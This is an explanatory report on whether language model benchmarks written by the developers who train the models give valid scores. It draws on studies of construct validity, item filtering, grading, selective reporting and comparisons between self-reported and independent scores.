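# Validity of language model benchmarks written by the developers who train the models

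## What makes a benchmark valid, and what changes when the model's developer writes it?

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. AI companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers use the scores to choose between products. Under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks also help determine which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at the European Commission reviewed about 100 critical studies.

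A *developer-written benchmark* is one whose tasks, answer key or grader come from a company that also trains a model scored on it. How informative its scores are depends first on what a score on any benchmark can show.

### One legal question, from item to score

*LegalBench* (2023) is a collection of legal tasks that law academics, practising lawyers and computational researchers built together. One task concerns hearsay, which US federal evidence law defines as an out-of-court statement offered to prove the truth of what it asserts. *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an example in which one side wants to prove that Tom was in town, and the question is whether it is hearsay for its witness to testify that a friend, Susan, told her so.

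That question is an *item*, a single task in the benchmark. The *answer key* lists "Yes" because Susan spoke outside court and her statement is used to prove that what she said is true.

The *harness* is the software that gives a model its prompt, tools and files and collects its output. It can be very simple for the hearsay task. *Trace2Policy* (2026) used the same task, and its plainest prompt consisted of the item, the question of whether there was hearsay, and an instruction to answer with exactly Yes or No.

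The *grader* turns the output into a mark. For short answers, a *string grader* is enough. This is a program that scores text by exact match, by a regular expression (a search pattern, or "regex") or by shared words. Longer answers need another method, such as a *rubric*, a list of criteria that the benchmark's authors fix in advance, each worth points or marked pass or fail. A lawyer can apply the rubric, or a language model can, in which case it is called a *model judge*.

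The last component is the *reported score*, which for the hearsay task is the share of 94 items that the model gets right. With a rubric, a company could truthfully publish more than one score, such as the *criterion pass rate* (the share of criteria that the answers meet) or the *all-pass rate* (the share of tasks on which the answer meets every criterion). If a model drafts 20 memos and each meets nine of its ten criteria, the criterion pass rate is 90% and the all-pass rate is zero.

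The harness alone can move a score a long way. *Trace2Policy* reports one model's accuracy on 19 ordinary hearsay items under three successive versions of the written instructions: 73.7%, then 94.7%, then 84.2%. The model and the items stayed the same. (With so few items each answer is worth more than five points, so the whole swing is four answers up and two down.)

### Measuring the right thing

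The people who built the hearsay task wanted to learn about legal reasoning, and the item about Tom's whereabouts is a very small sample of it. Legal reasoning is the *construct*, the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure and that nobody can observe directly. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for traits such as personality. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that it also applies to language models because users care whether a system can do mathematics, and a score on any particular mathematics benchmark matters only as evidence of that.

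*Reliability*, as distinct from validity, is how little a score changes when the grader, the run or the sample of items changes. A test can have a reliable grader and very poor validity. Suppose a test has ten items like Tom's, each with a witness who repeats what a friend told her, and the answer to every item is "Yes". A crude program that answers "Yes" whenever it finds the word "told" will get ten out of ten, and the string grader will return the same score however many times it marks those answers.

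In another item from *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning*, the point to prove is that Arthur knew English, and the evidence is that he told Bill, in English, that he suspected Mary was a bank robber. This is not hearsay, because the statement is used to show that Arthur knew English, not that Mary is guilty. The crude program wrongly answers "Yes" because it finds the word "told". The ten-item test therefore measured word detection, even though its grader was perfectly consistent.

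A correct answer can also hide a lack of reasoning. In another *LegalBench* item, Alice sells Bob her bike for $50, and the model must say whether the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales of goods, or the common law governs the contract. The answer is the Code. *LegalBench* treats an explanation that only restates the facts and the outcome as correct but without analysis. A better explanation also states that a bike is a good. A grader that looks only for the name of the Code gives both explanations the same mark.

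Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for mismatches of this sort by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They reasoned that two tests of the same construct should rank the models similarly, and more similarly than tests of different constructs do. But the accuracy score of BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, ranked models more as reasoning benchmarks do than as other bias benchmarks do. One BBQ-style item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right choice is "not answerable". A model might pick John because it is biased or because it reasons poorly, and its accuracy score would be the same either way.

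In their data on benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), using a model as the judge was a better predictor of which tests would rank models alike than measuring the same construct was. Correlations cannot explain why two rankings agree, and a broad concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts, so a weak correlation is a reason to read the test items. Still, the result fits a warning from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the EU. Its guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), warns that once evaluators decide to automate grading, they come under pressure to test whatever a machine can score easily.

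### The Oxford-led review of 445 benchmark papers

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review led from the University of Oxford, examines how carefully benchmark papers treat validity. The team started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened these down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers coded each paper on how it defined its construct, chose its items, scored the answers and argued from the results. Two reviewers coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect), so small differences between the review's percentages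 are weak evidence.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring. The reviewers judged 47.8% of these definitions to be contested, with "harmlessness" a typical case. In the raw counts in the paper's appendix, however, contested definitions slightly outnumber widely agreed ones, 225 to 203, so it is safer to say that about half were contested.

Existing benchmarks supplied at least part of the data for 42.6% of the benchmarks, and human exams and other existing sources supplied data for 38.2%; a single benchmark could fall into both groups. An author who reuses items inherits choices made for another purpose. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Reused items also carry a greater risk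 of *contamination*, the presence of benchmark items or answers in a model's training data.

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Leaving these out matters most for small benchmarks. On a test of 94 items, a score of 80% has a margin of error of roughly eight points, so another model that scores 84% may be ahead only because of which questions were chosen. Scores also vary from run to run. Anthropic's guide to writing tests, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of a system that succeeds at a task 75% of the time and so has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

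Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their sample excludes benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review, and only 33 of the papers had purely industrial authorship. The percentages therefore don't measure the quality of developer-written benchmarks. They do suggest that weak validity is common even where most teams include academics, so a developer's authorship adds to several existing concerns.

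The review's worked example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems released in 2021 by OpenAI, itself a model developer. Bean and colleagues call it "generally valid" for grade-school maths but are more doubtful about extending the result to logical reasoning. They would have liked a *held-out set*, meaning items kept out of training and usually private. Models did markedly worse on fresh questions of the same kind, which suggests contamination. Even so, GSM8K is fair evidence that a developer can write a decent benchmark.

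No settled standard yet fills the gaps the review found. NIST, the US standards agency, announced draft guidance in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which described consistent practices for valid AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

### Four ways a developer can be involved

A developer that writes a benchmark's items decides which tasks represent the construct and usually which answers are correct. It also has the items before anyone else, so outsiders depend on it to keep the items out of its training data.

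A developer who writes the grader decides what earns credit. The Anthropic guide describes how Descript, a video-editing company, tests its editing agent with model judges. Descript's product team sets the criteria, and people periodically check the judges' marks. A model judge may also show *self-preference*, a tendency to score its own outputs, or those of related models, higher than they deserve.

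A developer can pay for a test that others write. OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that Epoch AI disclosed the funding after OpenAI had announced its performance on the supposedly hidden benchmark. Funding a test does not make it developer-written, but until the disclosure, readers who assumed the two organisations were independent lacked a relevant fact.

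A developer can also choose which results to report, even from benchmarks it did not write. Kearns cites 2025 research which found that selective reporting of commercial models' results had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Selective reporting can also leave a construct unmeasured. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases. Accuracy is the BBQ score that behaves like a reasoning test.

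### Conflict of interest

Each kind of involvement puts a company that publishes scores for its own model in a conflict of interest. In a 2009 report, the Institute of Medicine defined a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. For a benchmark, the primary interest is an accurate measurement and the secondary interest is selling the model. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* states explicitly that the conflict exists whether or not anyone behaves badly.

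However, *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* limits the term to positions in which other people rely on one's judgment, so having an interest is not enough. On that reading, a company that tests its model in private to find faults has no conflict of interest towards the public, but it has one once it publishes the score for buyers to rely on.

Some authors handle the conflict of interest by leaving their own products out of the comparison. *IBIB* (2026) ranks eleven business AI systems, several of them from competitors of Iterate.ai, which employs all the authors and paid for the study. The authors disclose this, and none of the eleven systems is an Iterate.ai product. They therefore can't favor their own product in the ranking, but they could still have an interest in how Iterate.ai's competitors rank.

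A conflict of interest may also have no visible effect. *SemVerBench* (2026), a test of rules about software versions, used language models from several companies to propose most of its items. It then compared each model's accuracy on items proposed by its own company's models with its accuracy on items proposed by other companies' models. No model did significantly better on items from its own company's models, and Gemini did worse on them (70.0% against 83.9%). The check is weak, because with 60 items per model family, even a ten-point advantage for GPT-4.1 was not statistically significant. The result also may not apply to tests that a company's staff write for a product launch, since models proposed the items compared here.

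### Why developers write tests at all

Often no suitable test exists. *LegalBench* has no long documents and no questions on which reasonable lawyers differ, and it leans heavily towards American law and contracts. A company whose product reviews long leases under another country's law could use little of it. Medicine has the same problem. Eriksson and colleagues cite a comparison of clinicians' stated needs with the available benchmarks, in which the most urgently requested tasks had no tests.

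Developers also write their own benchmarks because they may already employ the experts needed. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts in the field would independently reach the same pass or fail verdict, and writing such tasks takes specialists' time. The *LegalBench* team found its specialists through a public call in August 2022, whereas a company that builds legal software can ask the lawyers it employs.

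Developers also see failures first. Anthropic advises teams to turn user complaints from their bug trackers and support queues into test items, and considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a great start. Outsiders cannot easily do this because they do not have the complaints.

A benchmark can also reach *saturation*, when it no longer separates the strongest models. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software, and Anthropic reported in January 2026 that scores on it had risen from 40% to above 80% in one year. A saturated benchmark needs a harder replacement, and the company with the strongest model may well be the first to notice that it needs one.

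Eriksson and colleagues also identify a commercial motive. Benchmarks serve as marketing, and many from industry focus on tasks with a high potential economic reward. A test that a team wrote to guide engineering can end up being used as marketing, even if it wasn't designed for that. Anthropic recommends that a test of new capabilities start with a low pass rate and target tasks that the team's own system often fails, which is sensible for deciding what to fix next. But a buyer comparing products needs items that represent the buyer's own work, including tasks that the developer's model already does well and tasks that only its competitors get wrong.

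## How can writing the test favour the author's own model without any cheating?

An author who doesn't leak answers or falsify scores still has to decide what to test, which items to keep and how to weight them, which rival models to include and what settings and tools they get, who grades the answers, and whether to publish. Each decision can change the gap between two models' scores. In *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) list 44 practices that can make a reported result misleading or hard to check, and mark more than half as plausibly accidental.

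### What to test

A company usually tests the kind of work its product does. That is sensible, but it means the test favours tasks the company has spent years on.

Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, examined how much the choice of test can matter, using statistical software for biology rather than language models. They took two programs that sort cancer patients into subtypes and two that find genes whose activity differs between groups. The authors of each program had published a test on which it did well. When Nießl and colleagues ran each program on the test that the other program's authors had designed, three of the four did worse. The data sets made the biggest difference, even for the two cancer programs, whose authors had drawn on the same public archive. (One team used 34 data sets and the other used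 10, and they prepared the data differently.)

Four programs are too few to give a rate, and the re-testers knew the programs less well than their authors did. The paper is more useful for its account of how the bias arises. Many design choices have no single right answer, and honest researchers tend to choose the options that favour the result they hope for. Bias can also arise when a team keeps improving its program against one test, because the program comes to suit that test.

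Preregistration, which means publishing the design before running anything, stops an author from changing the test after seeing the results. As Nießl and colleagues point out, it doesn't stop the author from planning a favourable test. Reusing an existing design gives more protection. NEMO, the one program that held up, had used a design that its authors had already fixed for an earlier comparison of other programs. But an old design may miss what a new product does differently.

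### Which items to keep

Suppose a pool has 1,000 items. Models A and B each miss 300 of them, including 150 that both miss, so both score 70%. The author wants a harder test and keeps only the 300 items that A missed. A now scores 0%, while B scores 50% because it got 150 of these items right.

| Items the author keeps | Number | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 70% | 70% |
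| Those A missed | 300 | 0% | 50% |
| Those B missed | 300 | 50% | 0% |
| Those either missed | 450 | 33% | 33% |
| Those both missed | 150 | 0% | 0% |

If A is the author's own model, this filter puts the author's model at a disadvantage. If A is a rival's model and B is the author's, B gets a 50-point lead over an equally good competitor, even though every answer is marked correctly. Filtering on both models' misses treats A and B alike, but a third model that wasn't used in the filtering will usually still have an advantage over both.

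Authors filter questions to avoid saturation. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) gives this reason, noting that leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular test that covers many academic subjects. The exam is not a developer-written benchmark, since its 2,500 questions came from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, but its filter is unusually well documented.

Before a contributor submitted a question, the organisers' software tried it on four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also tried text-only questions on OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

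On the finished exam, the four main filter models scored between 2.7% and 8.0%. They scored above zero because a model's answers vary from run to run and some guesses are right. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, object that such a test penalises the filter models and gives any newcomer an artificial advantage. The scores only partly support this. Grok 2 was not used in the filtering and got 3.0%, less than three of the four filter models. Another newcomer, o3-mini, got 13.4% on the text-only questions against 7.8% for o1, but it may be the better model. The exam's own paper attributes the low scores partly to the filter and warns against reading much into small changes near zero.

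Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, built BigLaw Bench: Research in a similar way. In *Introducing BigLaw Bench*, Toulme (2026) explains that Harvey and its data partner, Snorkel AI, looked for problems in US case law that leading models could not solve even with web search. In one, a buyer acquires a company's assets, with part of the price depending on later results, and then reorganises the business. The model must assess whether the buyer broke the contract. Harvey counted an answer as a failure if it met less than 60% of the rubric's criteria, because it found that such answers were generally no help to a lawyer. Toulme writes that Harvey wanted a hard benchmark with realistic tasks, since it doesn't matter if a model fails at a task no lawyer needs.

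Toulme names none of the filter models and gives no scores, so outsiders can't tell which models will be at a disadvantage in later comparisons. Harvey wants to use the benchmark to track how foundation models (the general-purpose models that products like Harvey's run on) improve at research, and to investigate what better search systems and non-public data add. A new foundation model that is no better than the old ones would look like progress, because the problems weren't chosen using its failures. A Harvey system that outscored the filter models would have the same advantage.

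### Whom the filter hurts

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that helping to filter a test can lower a model's score but never raise it, provided that the answers used for filtering also count towards the score. For example, MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, excludes questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. One model's answer therefore affects whether a question is removed only when exactly four of the other seven got it right, and the question is then removed if the model is right and kept if it is wrong. Li applied this rule to stored MMLU results with random panels of models and estimated that helping to filter lowered each model's score by about 6.5 points on a panel of eight and about 1 point on a panel of 64.

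Part of the penalty also applies to answers that weren't used in the filtering. When Li filtered BigCodeBench, a programming test, using models' answers in one prompt format and then scored their answers in another, about a third of the penalty remained. If the same were true of legal research, a product that ran a filter model with new prompts would avoid about two-thirds of the penalty, so it could beat the bare model without being any better at the task.

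Related models also suffer, though less. When four of the eight models on the BigCodeBench panel came from one family, that family's other models scored about 0.7 points lower than when only one did. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found a stronger effect with older models and a harsher filter in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered four language tests with each of 18 models in turn. The ranking changed with the choice of filter, and models built from the same base as the filter did disproportionately badly. On one test with three possible answers, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after the strongest filter was applied. When scores are this close to guessing, a few answers either way can change the ranking.

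A developer can also filter out questions that its own models find easy. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *FrontierScience* how OpenAI discarded or revised questions for a science benchmark when its internal models answered them well. They say they expect the test to be biased against those models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still came first on the olympiad-style questions, with 77% to 76% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. That lead is only about one answer on 100 questions, but the filter is unlikely to explain it.

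Filtering also raises the share of faulty items, whichever model is used. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 items in the example above have a wrong answer key. A good model will be marked wrong on nearly all of them, so they make up 2% of the pool but almost 7% of A's misses. Phang and colleagues found that their filter favoured items on which human annotators disagreed. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam were not expected to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes, and a later audit estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers. Some of that disagreement is real scientific dispute. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found flaws such as wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes in all six of the physics benchmarks it audited, and concluded that these flaws made models look substantially weaker than they are.

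Li recommends that authors name the filter models, publish the rule and the item-by-item results, and report the filter models separately from the rest. Authors can also use a milder rule than requiring every model to fail. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) accepted a question if at most three of five models answered it correctly. Using more filter models reduces each model's own penalty, but in Li's data it did not reduce the part that came from related models. None of these measures removes wrong answer keys, because an expert has to work through an item to find the error.

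### How to weight the items

Suppose two models each write two legal memos, and a rubric awards up to ten points per memo. One model gets 7 on both, and the other gets 10 and 6. The second model has the better average, 8 against 7, but if the pass mark is 7, the first model passes twice and the second only once. An author who sees both results could reasonably choose to count passes because clients need dependable work, or to compare averages because clients value excellent work.

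*FrontierScience* counts an answer to a research question as a success if it earns at least 7 out of 10 points, though Wang and colleagues note that other thresholds are possible. The choice of weights can also favour a developer's own model. For example, a company whose product is good at finding legal cases may honestly believe that citations deserve half the points.

Authors can commit to the pass mark and the weight of each criterion before they run any model. They can also release the items, the answers and the marks for each criterion, so that a reader who cares more about analysis than citations can recalculate the result with different weights. Neither step helps with a criterion that the author never thought to include. Releasing the items also risks contamination. OpenAI released 160 of the more than 700 questions it had collected for *FrontierScience* and held back the rest.

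### Which rivals to include, and on what terms

Leaving out one strong competitor can make a method look superior when it is only as good as that competitor. Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, demonstrated this with a statistical prediction method they had invented and did not expect to work well. Under the plan they registered in advance, it performed almost identically to elastic net, the standard method they had modified to create it. They then made it look superior by altering the simulated data until it beat some competitors, removing elastic net from the comparison and reporting the favourable conditions.

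Developers have made uneven comparisons when launching models. Leech and colleagues point out that Anthropic compared Claude 3 with GPT-4 when a more powerful version, GPT-4 Turbo, was available. Google compared a Gemini score based on a majority vote over 32 answers with a GPT-4 Turbo score that did not use voting. Both scores in such a comparison may be accurate, but the gap between them reflects the effort behind each score as well as the quality of the models.

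Even when every model gets the same prompt, the test can favour the developer's own model, because a prompt that suits one model can fail another and developers know their own models best. Different tools can also give one model an advantage. If a legal company's system searches a licensed case-law database while its rivals search the open web, the result may help a buyer choose between products, but it won't show which model reasons better.

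A rule set before the test, such as "the newest public model from each of these five companies", prevents the author from quietly dropping a rival that does well. For the settings, Nießl and colleagues suggest involving each competing method's developers, who can check that the tester is using it properly, though rivals may decline. Testing with expert tuning also doesn't measure how well the product works when an ordinary lawyer uses it, which is what most buyers want to know.

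### Who grades

Employees who know which answer came from their company's model may give it the benefit of the doubt. Blind grading, which hides the models' names from graders, addresses this, but it works less well when graders can recognise their model's style, for instance because the model always opens a memo with a boxed summary.

Hiding the names helps even less when the judge is a model, because it responds to the text itself. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that model judges favoured models trained on text that the judge, or a related model, had generated. This preference could have affected *FrontierScience*, where OpenAI's GPT-5 marked the research answers, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 shared the top score of 25%. Wang and colleagues report that model and human marks did not differ meaningfully under the rubrics. Still, any leniency towards related models would have helped OpenAI, while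 OpenAI's filter worked against its own models, and the published scores don't show which effect was larger.

The developer can hire outside graders or use a judge model from a company with no model in the comparison, but either will still apply the developer's rubric.

### Whether to publish

Suppose two models are equally good, and the gap between their scores varies randomly from one test design to another, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points. If the author tries ten designs and publishes the one that most favours their own model, that model's expected lead is about 3.1 points, because the largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected lead is 1.1 points with two designs and about 4 with 27.

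The calculation assumes that the designs are independent. Ten versions of a test that share most of their items would produce a smaller lead. The author can select a favourable design unintentionally, since the first nine may feel like drafts with problems to fix. An error bar on the published score won't show this selection, because it covers only chance within the tenth design and not the differences between that design and the nine the author abandoned.

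On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, companies have made many attempts of a related kind. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, identified 27 model variants that Meta tested there privately before it released Llama 4, and found that the Arena allowed a few favoured companies to withhold scores. These were different models on one test, rather than different tests of one model, but publishing only the highest score inflates it for the same reason. (Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the Arena, as they disclose.)

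Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every submitted score permanently. An organiser can enforce that on its own leaderboard, but when a developer runs its own test on its own computers, nobody outside can count the attempts. Preregistration has the same weakness, because a company can try ten designs in private and then register the one that most favours its model. Repeating that test on new items may not help, since any bias that comes from the design will remain. A test that somebody else designed would be more informative.

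### When one team writes both the training data and the test

The hardest bias to detect can arise without any selection of test items, when the same people's preferences shape both the training data and the benchmark. For example, lawyers at a legal AI company might believe that a good memo states its conclusion first, cites the controlling case in the opening paragraph and ends with the main counter-argument. They write thousands of training examples in that form, and later write a benchmark whose rubric rewards the same structure. A rival model's memo that gives the same advice in a different order loses points. No test item has entered the training data, so a contamination check would not detect the bias.

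Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, measured a simple form of this effect. Using the science questions in OpenBookQA, they trained a model on some writers' questions and tested it on questions by five other writers, repeating this with five different groups. Accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. In a separate experiment, they moved a small share of one prolific writer's questions into the training data. Accuracy on that writer's other questions rose by 10 to 20 points, so the questions were not simply harder. On a far larger data set with 380 writers, the same change made little difference. The model was BERT, which is very small by current standards, so the size of the effect may be different for today's models.

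Ordinary engineering can make training data and tests more alike. Harvey describes one task in its wider BigLaw Bench as a "canary" for collecting more data on how well models have absorbed legal rules. If a model confuses two rules of evidence, Harvey's researchers ask which other rules it may also get wrong. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but if the same people then wrote training examples about those rules, their view of what matters in legal work would shape both the model and its test.

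Geva and colleagues recommend having different people write the training and test data. For a legal benchmark, that could mean hiring outside lawyers who have not seen the company's style guide or its model's answers. These lawyers may still share the company's idea of a good memo, because lawyers learn to write memos in similar schools and firms. That idea may be right, in which case the company's model deserves its lead. One way to find out is to show unlabelled memos to clients who helped write neither the training data nor the test, and ask which they would rather use.

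## Do developers' own benchmarks favour their own models in practice?

Nobody appears to have measured directly, across many companies' benchmarks, whether models do better on their own developer's benchmarks than on others. Indirect evidence suggests that authorship gives a clear advantage when the same party writes the questions and answer key and marks the responses, and a much smaller one when someone else supplies the answer key.

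### Which benchmarks companies advertise

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, listed the benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted when they released 139 models in 2025. They drew on press releases and company blogs but not model cards, the more technical documents that often accompany a release. The companies' choices overlap very little. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in just one release. Even the most popular, the AIME 2025 mathematics exam, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements.

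A benchmark that only one developer uses is not necessarily biased. It may be new, or it may cover a language or a kind of task that other companies don't advertise. Someone other than the developer may also have created it. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had fully or partly created and then used to test its own model, so at least 110 of the 146 benchmarks used by only one developer each were created by someone else. The low overlap mainly makes comparison harder, because a buyer who wants to know how a rival model does on the same test often has to rely on the company that chose the test.

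The 36 benchmarks make up about 16% of the list, and OpenAI created 10 of them. Of the 36, 52.8% came out in 2025, compared with 28.1% of the whole list. Baack and colleagues see a growing trend, but they have only one year of announcements. A company is also most likely to promote its own benchmark when the benchmark is new, so older in-house benchmarks may have dropped out of the announcements.

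The study counts benchmarks but does not compare scores, so it does not show how often the author's model came first on those 36. It covers only general-purpose developers, not specialist legal companies.

### Self-reported and independent scores on the same test

Several groups have checked whether outsiders get the same scores as developers. Epoch AI did so with GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. For each of eight developers, it took the best-performing model it had tested and compared its own score with the published one.

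Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch AI's. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had the largest of these gaps, with a published score of 69.8% against Epoch AI's 67.0%. Mistral Large's published score was lower than Epoch AI's, at 48.6% against 51.3%, but it came from a third party whose result Mistral had endorsed. Across all eight models, the published scores averaged about 0.7 points higher, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

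The check could detect only large exaggerations. Epoch AI's standard errors ranged from 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a single model's gap had to reach roughly four to six points to count as significant. Much of that uncertainty probably comes from having only 198 questions, and both sides used the same questions, so the check was likely to miss a real gap of a point or two.

SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project from a research fellowship in AI safety, found a larger difference. In 194 pairs of scores, the developers' figures averaged 5.0 points above the independent ones (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 6.6), with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. The estimate is shaky because the pairs cover only 15 benchmarks and language models did much of the matching. SPAR's *How We Built This* mentions 27 problems the project found in its own method, including a bias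 towards reasoning models in the choice of model variants. It also presents a pair with a 0.2-point gap as typical of the overall mean, which conflicts with the 5.0-point average.

A developer can report a score honestly and outsiders can still fail to reproduce it, because they use different settings. *dQwen3.5* (2026), which introduces its own small language models, remeasured 18 scores that other teams had published for their models. The median difference was about two points, but two coding scores differed by roughly 13, including one published as 57.9% that came out at 44.5% in the rerun. The paper attributes both large gaps to differences in how the model generates its answer or how a program cleans up that answer before marking.

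The harness can matter just as much. Epoch AI reports that switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, changed results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. If a developer runs its model in the harness that suits it best, the score it reports is true, but customers who use a different harness may never get the same result.

Published scores can also change within days. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had raised some scores for its Astra model between the first and final versions of the launch post. A company spokesperson said the changes were fixes and that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points".

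Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 public results for *Evaluation Cards* and found that 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark had scores from only one party. They also examined 181 sets of results in which more than one organisation had reported a score on the same measure. In 51.9% of these, the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. They don't say whether the developers' scores were usually higher, and the threshold doesn't account for chance variation.

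Developers also often copy rivals' scores instead of measuring them. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 22 of the reports, the developers had copied some or all of the rivals' scores from elsewhere. Developers reran the rivals' models under a single setup in only eight reports, and only eight included any third-party evaluation.

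In all these checks, someone else runs the same test. This can expose a company that exaggerates its score, but not a test that favours its developer's models, because an outsider who reruns that test correctly will get the same biased result.

### Tests that models wrote

To isolate the effect of authorship, an experiment has to change who writes the test. Researchers have done this by having language models write the tests, because a model can write hundreds of items for little money and several models can follow the same instructions.

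*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested models on translation into English from four languages with little online text: Aymara, Bemba, Kurdish and Luo. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 passages per language. All three models translated every passage, and the model that wrote the passage graded all three translations. The table gives each model's average rank, where lower is better.

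| Model ranked | On Gemini's test | On GPT's test | On Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Every model ranked itself first. This was partly due to self-preference in grading, so Xu and colleagues repeated the test with a separate program, MetricX-QE, as the grader. They measured bias as the difference between the rank a model gave itself and the average rank the other two gave it. Claude's bias fell from 0.55 places to 0.09, so nearly all of it had come from the grading. GPT's fell only from 0.29 to 0.24, so most of it had come from the passages GPT wrote.

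The passages helped the models that wrote them because the models wrote these languages poorly and relied on stock patterns. More than a fifth of Gemini's passages were full of repeated phrases, and models translated their own repetitive text better than other models did. When the models wrote the passages in English and translated them into Aymara or Bemba, the bias was at most 0.15 of a place in either direction.

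Xu and colleagues had no human judgments of which translations were best. They used the other two models' rankings as a stand-in for true quality, but those models have their own biases. Four of the five researchers work at Google, which makes both Gemini and MetricX-QE, though they report bias in Gemini too.

*SemVerBench*, a test of software version rules, found no significant advantage of this kind. One rule in the test is that in Cargo, a tool that manages add-on code for the Rust programming language, a request for version ">1" means 2.0.0 or later, so it excludes 1.0.5. Claude, GPT and Gemini models proposed questions about such rules, and the researchers discarded the models' suggested answers. They kept a question only if two independently written programs produced the same answer. A model that proposed questions could therefore influence which ones were in the test, but not the answers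 or the marks.

The figures are consistent with some favouritism, since five of the six models scored between 3 and 10 points higher on items from their own company's models. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4.1's ten-point gap runs from about –2 to +22 points.

The same pattern could also arise without favouritism if Gemini wrote harder questions than the other two models. Gemini would then do worse on its own items than on the rest, while the Claude and GPT models would do better on their own items, because the rest would include Gemini's harder ones. A better comparison would measure whether a model's lead over its rivals is larger on the items it wrote than on other items.

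Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven models each write a mathematics test and a language-understanding test. They divided each model's accuracy on its own tests by the average accuracy of all seven models on the same tests, and did the same for existing tests written by people. On average, a model's ratio was 0.103 higher on its own mathematics test than on the human-written one, and 0.058 higher for language. A model with average accuracy on the human-written mathematics test would therefore look about 10% better than average on its own test.

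Yuan and colleagues then looked for the cause. When each model only rephrased the human questions, its ratio rose by about 0.02 in mathematics. When it only wrote the answer key for the original human questions, its ratio rose by 0.092. They attribute 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language to wrong answers in the key. These shares are rough, because the separate effects add up to more than the overall bias. A model that makes a mistake while writing the key tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test, so it gets a mark for the wrong answer while a rival that answers correctly loses the mark.

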